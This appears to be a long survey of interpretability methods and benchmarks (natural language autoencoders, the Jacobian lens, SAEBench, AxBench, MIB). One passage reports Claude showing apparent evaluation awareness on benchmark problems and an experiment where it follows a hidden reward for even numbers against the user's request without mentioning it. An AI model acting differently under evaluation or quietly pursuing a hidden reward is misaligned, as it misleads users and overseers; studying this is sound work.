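$$q_i \cdot k_j = \Big(\sum_a q_i^{(a)}\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_b k_j^{(b)}\Big) = \sum_a \sum_b q_i^{(a)} \cdot k_j^{(b)}$$

and each term belongs to one pair of features. For "Aunt Sally", a large term should pair a query feature for "this word is Aunt" with a key feature for "the previous word was Aunt". With 100 active features at each token there are 10,000 pairs, so the tool lists only the top ones. This fills the gap that Ameisen and colleagues considered among the most important, though so far on Neuronpedia only for one small model.

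### Explanations in plain English

Attribution graphs take a lot of time to read. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic published a method that produces ordinary text instead, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to turn an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the other, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into an activation. Their measure of success is the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

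$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude, which brings the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

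That score does not require the description to be true, and the verbalizer often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes and claims that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than details. A reader can check an invented quotation against the text, but not a claim about what the model was thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, does not classify even an implausible description as false, because it might still describe the underlying computation.

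Anthropic released its training code and trained natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models. Neuronpedia hosts two of them, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. The resulting 1,920 tokens an hour are enough to examine some conversations closely but not to survey thousands. Lin and Chanin also asked for benchmarks that are hard to game. Slava Chalnev, an outside researcher, independently developed much the same method, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on anything special about Claude.

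The Jacobian lens, which followed in July 2026, is a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. If slightly changing the activation in some direction made "rabbit" more likely in nearly all of those contexts, the lens would associate that direction with "rabbit", even where the model doesn't go on to write the word.

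Anthropic's researchers used the lens to argue that language models have something that functions like a global workspace. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a proposed system that makes a small part of the brain's activity available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

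Neuronpedia added the lens within days of the paper and, according to its blog, an improved version in October. The method also takes little work to rebuild. *JLence*'s developer found no public code for Anthropic's post, so wrote a few hundred lines from the description and ran them on a 64 GB Mac with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One of the project's checks compares the computed effects with those of actually nudging the activations, and they agree to within about 1–2%. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the directions represent the model's thoughts.

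### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can now test all three methods on open models and find errors in the mathematics, the code and the general claims about what the methods reveal. They can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights are private. Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so readers can inspect the features and judge whether the labels seem right. But they can't suppress a feature, try another prompt, or see the graphs that Anthropic chose not to publish.

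Replicating a finding about Claude on an open model makes the finding more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The Dallas experiment shows that Gemma 2 2B uses an intermediate Texas step, and it would be a little surprising if a more capable model with similar training didn't. A failure to replicate would be harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude plans its rhymes. If researchers found no such planning in Gemma, the method might be at fault, or the small model might be worse at poetry.

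The claims that matter most for safety are also the hardest to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of Claude's activations indicated awareness of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of the real conversations examined. Repeating this measurement would require Claude's activations, an NLA trained on them and private user data. Anthropic did test the measure in sensible ways. For example, measured awareness fell when the test scenarios were rewritten to be more realistic, as it should if the measure works. Outsiders could run the same tests on Gemma or Llama, but they would get a different percentage, which wouldn't show whether 26% is right for Claude.

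Outside researchers can sometimes check only part of a result. In one experiment, a user asks Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Anyone with access to that model can test this, although the behavior is sensitive to the exact prompt. Only Anthropic can check the second claim, that changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and feeding the edit back into the model makes odd answers more common.

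Anthropic also consulted outside experts about the Jacobian lens. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey in May and June 2026, while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Critics who can get a company to re-examine its work are more useful than readers of a finished paper, but they still depend on the company to run the experiments. Bau's proposal to host closed models behind the NNsight interface would remove that dependence.

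## SAEBench and AxBench: testing the published autoencoders

Anyone can download the SAEs in Gemma Scope and test them, whereas outsiders can check only part of what Anthropic reports about Claude. By early 2025, several groups were comparing SAEs with one another or with much simpler methods for the same jobs. The results were mostly disappointing, though researchers were still disputing some of them in 2026.

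### Eight measures for 200 autoencoders

Researchers who proposed a new SAE design usually showed that it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. In March 2025, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues published *SAEBench* to find out whether such gains carry over to anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia 160M. Every SAE for a given model saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in the training data can't explain differences in the scores. They then scored the SAEs on eight measures:

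| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a feature's description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a known property, such as a text's language |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature goes missing on some of the words it should cover |
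| RAVEL | Whether changing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

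The absorption measure extends the first-letter test that Chanin and colleagues had used. To score an SAE on the letter S, Karvonen and colleagues first train a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a single direction in the activations, to recognize words that begin with it. Next, they find the SAE's main "starts with S" feature, or features if there are several. For each word, $M$ is how much of the probe's direction the main features contribute, and $A$ is how much other features contribute. The score is

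$$\text{absorption} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

It counts as zero if the main features already account for everything the probe finds. In a made-up example, the probe finds 10 units of "starts with S" in each of three words:

| Word | Main feature | Other features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| shirt | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| short | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The average is 0.42. SAEBench reports one minus this number, 0.58, so that higher is better on every measure.

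The usual proxies predicted the other measures poorly. At typical sparsity levels, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), but they reconstructed activations less accurately than some other designs. Someone choosing by reconstruction alone would have passed over the design that Google DeepMind later adopted for Gemma Scope 2. Making an SAE larger generally improved its reconstruction and made its features easier to describe. However, it also worsened absorption in every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka.

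Karvonen and colleagues report the eight measures separately, because any weighting used to combine them into a single score would be arbitrary. Neuronpedia hosts the results, and users can compare SAEs on the measures they care about. Separate scores seem right for choosing an SAE, although they leave the field without a single number to improve.

### An audit of the benchmark

A year later, SAEBench co-author Chanin found serious problems with two of those five measures, SCR and TPP, and recommended that researchers stop using them (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026).

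Chanin first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the test's random seed. With 50 features deleted, TPP averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. With that much noise, two SAEs' scores would have to differ by about 0.083, almost the whole average, before a single run of each could reliably separate them. Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as if training made an SAE worse.

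The last check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and constructed a perfect SAE from the true features. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones.

Matryoshka's other three wins still stand, with qualifications. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, since it is meant to diagnose one specific failure. SAEBench's original sparse probing, which uses five datasets, is noisy when it relies on a single feature. A newer version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit, but even it did not separate similar SAEs well. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores distinguished them with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. So the proxies that SAEBench was meant to improve on are still the most precise scores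 available, though they are not necessarily the right ones to use.

Chanin also cites a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues, who report that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and editing a model's behavior. If that holds up, a good score on those tests is weak evidence that training has found anything meaningful.

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench mainly to rank SAEs against one another. They acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so a researcher also needs to know whether the best SAE is worth using.

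### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. This might seem to favor SAEs, because every concept was supposed to have its own feature.

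The methods that needed training got 144 short texts per concept. Half were responses GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses. At the prices Wu and colleagues report, the texts for one concept cost less than a cent. The simplest method, difference-in-means (DiffMean), subtracts the average activation on one half from the average on the other, which is how Marks and Tegmark found their truth direction.

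Wu and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a method gives a text containing the concept a higher score than one without it. This measure is the AUROC, and guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

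Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, while a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores 0 if the user asked for a recipe and didn't get one. Wu and colleagues chose a steering strength for each method and concept using half of the instructions, then tested it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
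|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept and uses it for both detecting the concept and steering. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, worked best for steering by a wide margin.

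The two SAE rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training texts, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did about as well, and choosing features this way didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor results are partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words rather than broader ideas. In effect, they tested Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia's labels together, which is reasonable because most users rely on both.

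SAEs may reveal concepts that nobody was looking for, an advantage the comparison left out. DiffMean can find a direction only for a concept that somebody has already thought of.

### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They kept its scoring method but replaced the labels, matching features to the tags that people put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum, rather than having a language model describe each feature. A feature counts as predicting a tag if it is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens. A good match predicts its tag often and rarely wrongly. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

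They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with these features. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored roughly 0.6 on this model. DiffMean had scored 0.32 and 0.16 at the two layers Wu and colleagues tested. Prompting still did better than the SAEs.

It's less clear that SAEs have caught up with LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't rerun it on their own concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, probably because "baseball" is easier to work into a response than many of the old descriptions, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best-matched features, while AxBench sampled from the whole list. They say they chose a separate steering strength for each feature while AxBench used one for all, but the AxBench paper describes choosing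 the strength separately for every concept, so this probably explains little.

Their evidence about labels is stronger. On the concept rating alone, features with the new labels scored nearly as high as prompting, while a random sample of features with Neuronpedia's labels scored much lower. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so both selecting good features and relabeling them help. Using SAEs with fewer active features, which earlier work had recommended for steering, made little difference.

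The reply makes a good case that Gemma Scope contains features that steer well and that AxBench's average hid them, but it gives no practical reason to steer with an SAE instead of writing a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen more or less agree. They call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model and expect it to be more useful in research, where successful steering can confirm that a feature's label is right.

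### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried to find conditions that would favor SAEs. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They trained some classifiers on a model's raw activations and others on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They hoped that a few meaningful features would generalize better than thousands of raw activations, especially when training data was scarce or unreliable. Their main experiments used Gemma Scope, and they repeated the core ones with Llama Scope.

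With so many SAEs available, one of them will beat the alternatives on the test data by luck. To keep such wins from counting, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a researcher who has to choose a method before seeing the test results. Suppose logistic regression on raw activations scores 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE classifier scores 0.92, so the researcher picks the SAE. If the SAE then scores 0.88 on the test data and logistic regression would have scored 0.89, having the SAE as an option has lowered the researcher's test score by 0.01.

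With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when choosing among five standard methods. SAEs also gave no meaningful average improvement when training examples were few or one class was rare. Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts, and the SAE classifier generally did worse.

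One feature, for example, identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the test sentences were in French. Someone reading a label such as "mentions of living rooms" wouldn't know about this drop. Other labels were simply wrong. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

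Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token, where SAEs beat the standard methods 2.2% of the time. Switching to the highest activation raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 tasks, but it gave the SAEs information from the whole prompt while the standard methods still used one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use every token, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

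In their blog post *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative. Positive results from researchers who didn't look as hard for alternatives therefore deserve some suspicion.

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran their tasks on SAEs from the SAEBench collection, whose designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

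### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published negative results on a task closer to practical safety work, detecting whether a user is asking for help with something harmful. They trained classifiers on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 requests from different datasets. The test set included kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that the classifiers hadn't seen in training.

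A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single SAE feature could even fit the training data. An SAE classifier with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its score was only 0.002 lower on familiar requests but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that the probe needed. Testing only on familiar data would hardly have revealed this loss.

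The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe benefited from data cleaning that the SAE had made possible. While inspecting SAE features, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests was a question mark feature. Only the harmless set contained questions, and the team corrected this and similar differences before the final comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find comparable problems in their own datasets, but then found the same problems with ordinary classifiers.

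It's hard to know how far this generalizes. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly at the task. They were more worried by how hard it had been to find realistic tasks where SAEs beat simple methods, which they wouldn't expect if SAEs were a big advance.

### Same data, different features

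All these studies used particular SAEs, and another training run would have produced somewhat different ones, because training starts from random numbers that depend on a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched features in one SAE with features in the other and counted two matched features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

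Only 30% of the features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia 160M. Even among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger SAEs.

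Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more reassuring explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features were either stable, reappearing nearly every time, or unstable, hardly ever reappearing. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often, and their explanations were more likely to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

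The unstable features weren't just noise, however. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divided up the region differently. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns the three directions

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

and another learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

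The directions in each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is always 2/3 or −1/3, so no pair reaches 0.7, and by this test the two SAEs have nothing in common.

The 75% from GPT-2 is probably too high for the largest public SAEs, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as SAEs grew. They also used a stricter definition of a match, so the percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

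A published SAE is still a fixed reference for checking claims about a numbered feature, but it isn't a list of the model's concepts. Someone who searches Gemma Scope for a deception feature and finds none might have found one in an SAE trained with a different seed. Any feature they do find may be one of several ways to divide the same region of activation space. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful way to break up activations, without assuming that the model itself uses those pieces.

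The first Gemma Scope can't help with this problem, because DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the collection from the same seed. Some of the similarity between features in neighboring layers may therefore come from the shared seed. A researcher whose conclusion depends on one feature should look for it in a second SAE, such as one of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that differ only by seed. If no second SAE exists, the GPT-2 results suggest more caution with features that are rarely active or seem to detect pieces of words.

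### Do the tools choose the methods?

Public SAEs made it possible to test a popular method quickly. The AxBench paper appeared six months after Gemma Scope and the probing study a month later, and neither team had to train an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their reply on a single machine, in less than a day for most of the forums. Each team could also build on the others' work. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing that came out best in Chanin's audit adapts the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

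Using a well-known release also makes a negative result harder to dismiss. If Wu and colleagues had trained their own SAEs and found that they steered badly, defenders of SAEs could have blamed the training. That explanation is much less plausible for SAEs from Google DeepMind.

However, the same easy access may have drawn too many researchers to SAEs before anyone had tested them against simple alternatives, though this is conjecture. Smith and colleagues speculate that the field over-invested in SAEs, but they link this to hopes that the method would transform interpretability and don't mention the availability of tools. Interest in SAEs could also have led to the public collections, since SAEs had attracted a lot of attention in 2023, before most of the collections existed. A better test would compare how quickly SAE research grew on models that received a public collection and on similar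 models that didn't.

There is better evidence that available tools influence smaller decisions. Wu and colleagues preferred models that already had SAEs, to save on training, and stopped at Gemma 2 9B because no concept list was public for the 27B model. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, AxBench used SAEs with many active features because those were the ones Neuronpedia had labeled. Kantamneni and colleagues note that researchers could probably interpret an ordinary classifier much as they interpret an SAE feature, by finding the texts that activate it most, but that SAEs have the practical advantage of ready-made infrastructure such as Neuronpedia. If convenience affects the choice of model, layer and SAE, it probably has some effect on the choice of method too.

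Publishing the simple alternatives in an equally convenient form would reduce this bias. Wu and colleagues started doing this by releasing DiffMean and ReFT-r1 directions for about 16,000 Gemma Scope concepts, so researchers can now download a simple alternative along with the SAE.

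## MIB and the BlackboxNLP shared task: a scored competition

Researchers who run SAEBench on their own SAEs compute the scores themselves, on data they can see. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is closer to a common task framework, because its organizers keep some test data private and score other people's submissions on it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) explains that researchers had usually tested new methods with metrics they chose themselves, so it was hard to tell whether a new method was better than an old one.

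MIB has two tracks. In circuit localization, a method has to find the components and connections that a model uses for a task. In causal variable localization, it has to find where the model stores one intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

### Four tasks and some hidden sentences

| Task | What the model has to do | Private test examples |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Choose the right name | 1,000 |
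| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 1,000 for each operation |
| Multiple choice | Pick the color of an object that the prompt has just described | 50 |
| ARC | Answer grade-school science questions with four options | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily, and the other two tasks because researchers had not. A method that improves results only on familiar tasks may not be much use on others.

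Four of the five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an artificial model that the team trained to contain a known circuit. Not every model can do every task. GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right, so there would be little point in looking for its multiple-choice circuit. It gets 92% on IOI, compared with 99.3% and roughly 80% in earlier papers. Everyone who uses MIB has the same sentences and the same definition of a right answer, so two MIB results can't disagree because of differences in either.

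Each example also comes with a fixed partner, called a counterfactual input. When the scoring code switches off part of a model, it replaces that part's activations with those from the partner. In the IOI circuit tests, the original sentence might end with "Nick offered a nail to" and its partner with "John offered a nail to", which changes the right answer from "John" to "Nick". The choice of partner partly defines the task. If the partner had a random third name, the task would be to find whatever makes the model prefer the right name to a random one.

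The team published the training and validation data and one test set, and kept a second test set private. The private IOI sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones. Entrants upload a circuit or a featurizer (explained below), and the organizers run it on the private data and post the score on a public leaderboard.

### Scoring a circuit at ten sizes

To test a circuit, the scoring code replaces everything outside it with counterfactual activations, measures the logit difference $m$ between the two possible answers, and computes the circuit's faithfulness:

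$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the logit difference with the circuit $C$ intact, $m(N)$ is the full model's, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference when the code replaces everything. As with Nanda's patching score, 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the full model.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1 because some components, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves them out may give "John" a stronger advantage than the full model does.

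Most methods don't produce one definite circuit. They give every connection an importance score, and the researcher decides how many of the top ones to keep. A comparison at a single size would depend on that decision. Larger circuits also have an advantage, since a circuit with every connection has a faithfulness of exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculate two areas:

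$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

Here are two made-up methods, measured at only four sizes to keep the arithmetic short:

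| Share of connections | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each area is a sum of trapezoids, each calculated as the width of a step times its average height. For method A, CPR is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.86. For method B, it is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.18. CMD uses the distances from 1 instead and comes to 0.04 for A and 0.28 for B. So B scores better on CPR, and A scores better on CMD. Mueller and colleagues consider both measures valid. They recommend CPR for finding the components that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes.

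Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. Random circuits in GPT-2 small have a CMD of 0.75, which is the score for recovering none of the behavior at up to 50% of the connections and all of it at 100% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). By the same calculation, a method that reproduces the behavior perfectly with 1% of the connections, but fails with fewer, has a CMD of about 0.01, and one that needs 5% has a CMD of about 0.03. These scores are almost the same, although a person who wants to read the circuit would care a lot about having a fifth as many connections.

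### Which methods found the best circuits

The most direct method is to patch one connection at a time and measure the effect, which takes a separate run for each connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the difference between the original and counterfactual activations by the slope, which is how fast the logit difference changes with a small change in the activation.

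EAP's estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the logit difference rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the original activation is 3 and the counterfactual is 0, patching lowers the logit difference by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates an effect of 3 × 0 = 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the slope at several points between the two activations. With points at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the average slope is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.6. This is still too low, but it shows that the connection has an effect.

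These are some of the CMD scores from the published version of MIB:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen 2.5, IOI | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

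EAP-IG with varying inputs did best on average across both metrics. Scoring whole heads and MLPs did poorly, probably because MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing connections, which uses up the size limit quickly.

Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each connection separately, while the score depends on removing many together. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how much this difference can matter.

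### Swapping one intermediate result

In the causal variable track, a researcher starts with a simple algorithm that the model might be using and tries to find one of its variables inside the model. For the carried 1 in an addition, the test works like this:

1. The researcher names a layer and a token position. They also supply a featurizer, a reversible way of rewriting the activation there as a list of features, and say which of those features hold the carry.
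2. The scoring code runs the model on "30+47=". The ones digits add up to 7, so nothing is carried. The code saves the values of the chosen features.
3. It runs the model on "17+25=", overwrites those features with the saved values, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation.
4. In the proposed algorithm, changing the carry from 1 to 0 turns 42 into 32. If the model also answers 32, the swap succeeds.

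The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted output. (For IOI, the benchmark compares logits instead.)

Swaps can also separate two variables that usually change together. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is the fourth option, labeled D, and in the counterfactual it is the second option, labeled Q. If the researcher has found where the model stores the answer's position, the swap should produce B, the letter of the second option in the original question. If they have found where it stores the answer's letter, the swap should produce Q.

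Mueller and colleagues compared several featurizers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions from examples of swaps with known right outputs. The SAE features came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. "Neurons" here means the individual numbers in the activation, without any rewriting. For neurons, SAE features and principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), the team trained a mask to select the relevant ones. These are the percentages of successful swaps, averaged over layers:

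| Featurizer | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 77 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Principal components | 52 | 53 | 37 |
| SAE features | 51 | 58 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 44 | 46 | 35 |

DAS was bound to have an advantage because it trains on what the benchmark measures. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, since neither was made for these tasks and both got the same kind of mask. Although the SAEs were trained on billions of tokens, their features generally did no better than neurons and often did worse. They did worse on the multiple-choice task, where 110 training examples may be too few to choose well among many thousands of features, but also on the easy ARC questions, which have 2,251 training examples.

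Mueller and colleagues also describe SAEs as inconsistent, ranging from close to the best method to close to the worst. Testing them on a single variable could therefore make them look better or worse than they are overall.

No method convincingly found a variable for the carried 1. The models may not have one, and may instead add numbers with something like the lookup tables that appear in attribution graphs.

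### Four teams, ten methods

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, turned MIB into a contest. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), the call went out on 14 May and results were due on 1 August. Each team could submit twice a week. Much of the contest resembled the DARPA speech program, including the request for a short report on how each method worked.

Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and one team submitted two to the causal variable track. These four teams weren't all independent, since the causal variable team and one of the circuit teams had eight of their nine members in common, according to the author lists in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Another circuit team included two of the contest's organizers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov. Neutral organizers wouldn't normally enter their own contest, but the scoring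 was automatic and there's no sign that this affected the results.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in the hope that the methods' errors would partly cancel out. They refined EAP-IG's scores with edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask over the connections. They then averaged the result with the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG to form what they call a hybrid ensemble.

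Yaniv Nikankin's team changed how connections are selected. A connection's importance score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, which suggests the connection has no consistent role. The team recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved part of each circuit for connections that help the model reach the right answer, and used an optimization program to assemble the circuit instead of adding connections greedily.

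These are the scores on the private test set:

| Method | Metric | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen 2.5, IOI | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs) | CPR | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Hybrid ensemble | CPR | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| Edge selection | CPR | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 1.55 |
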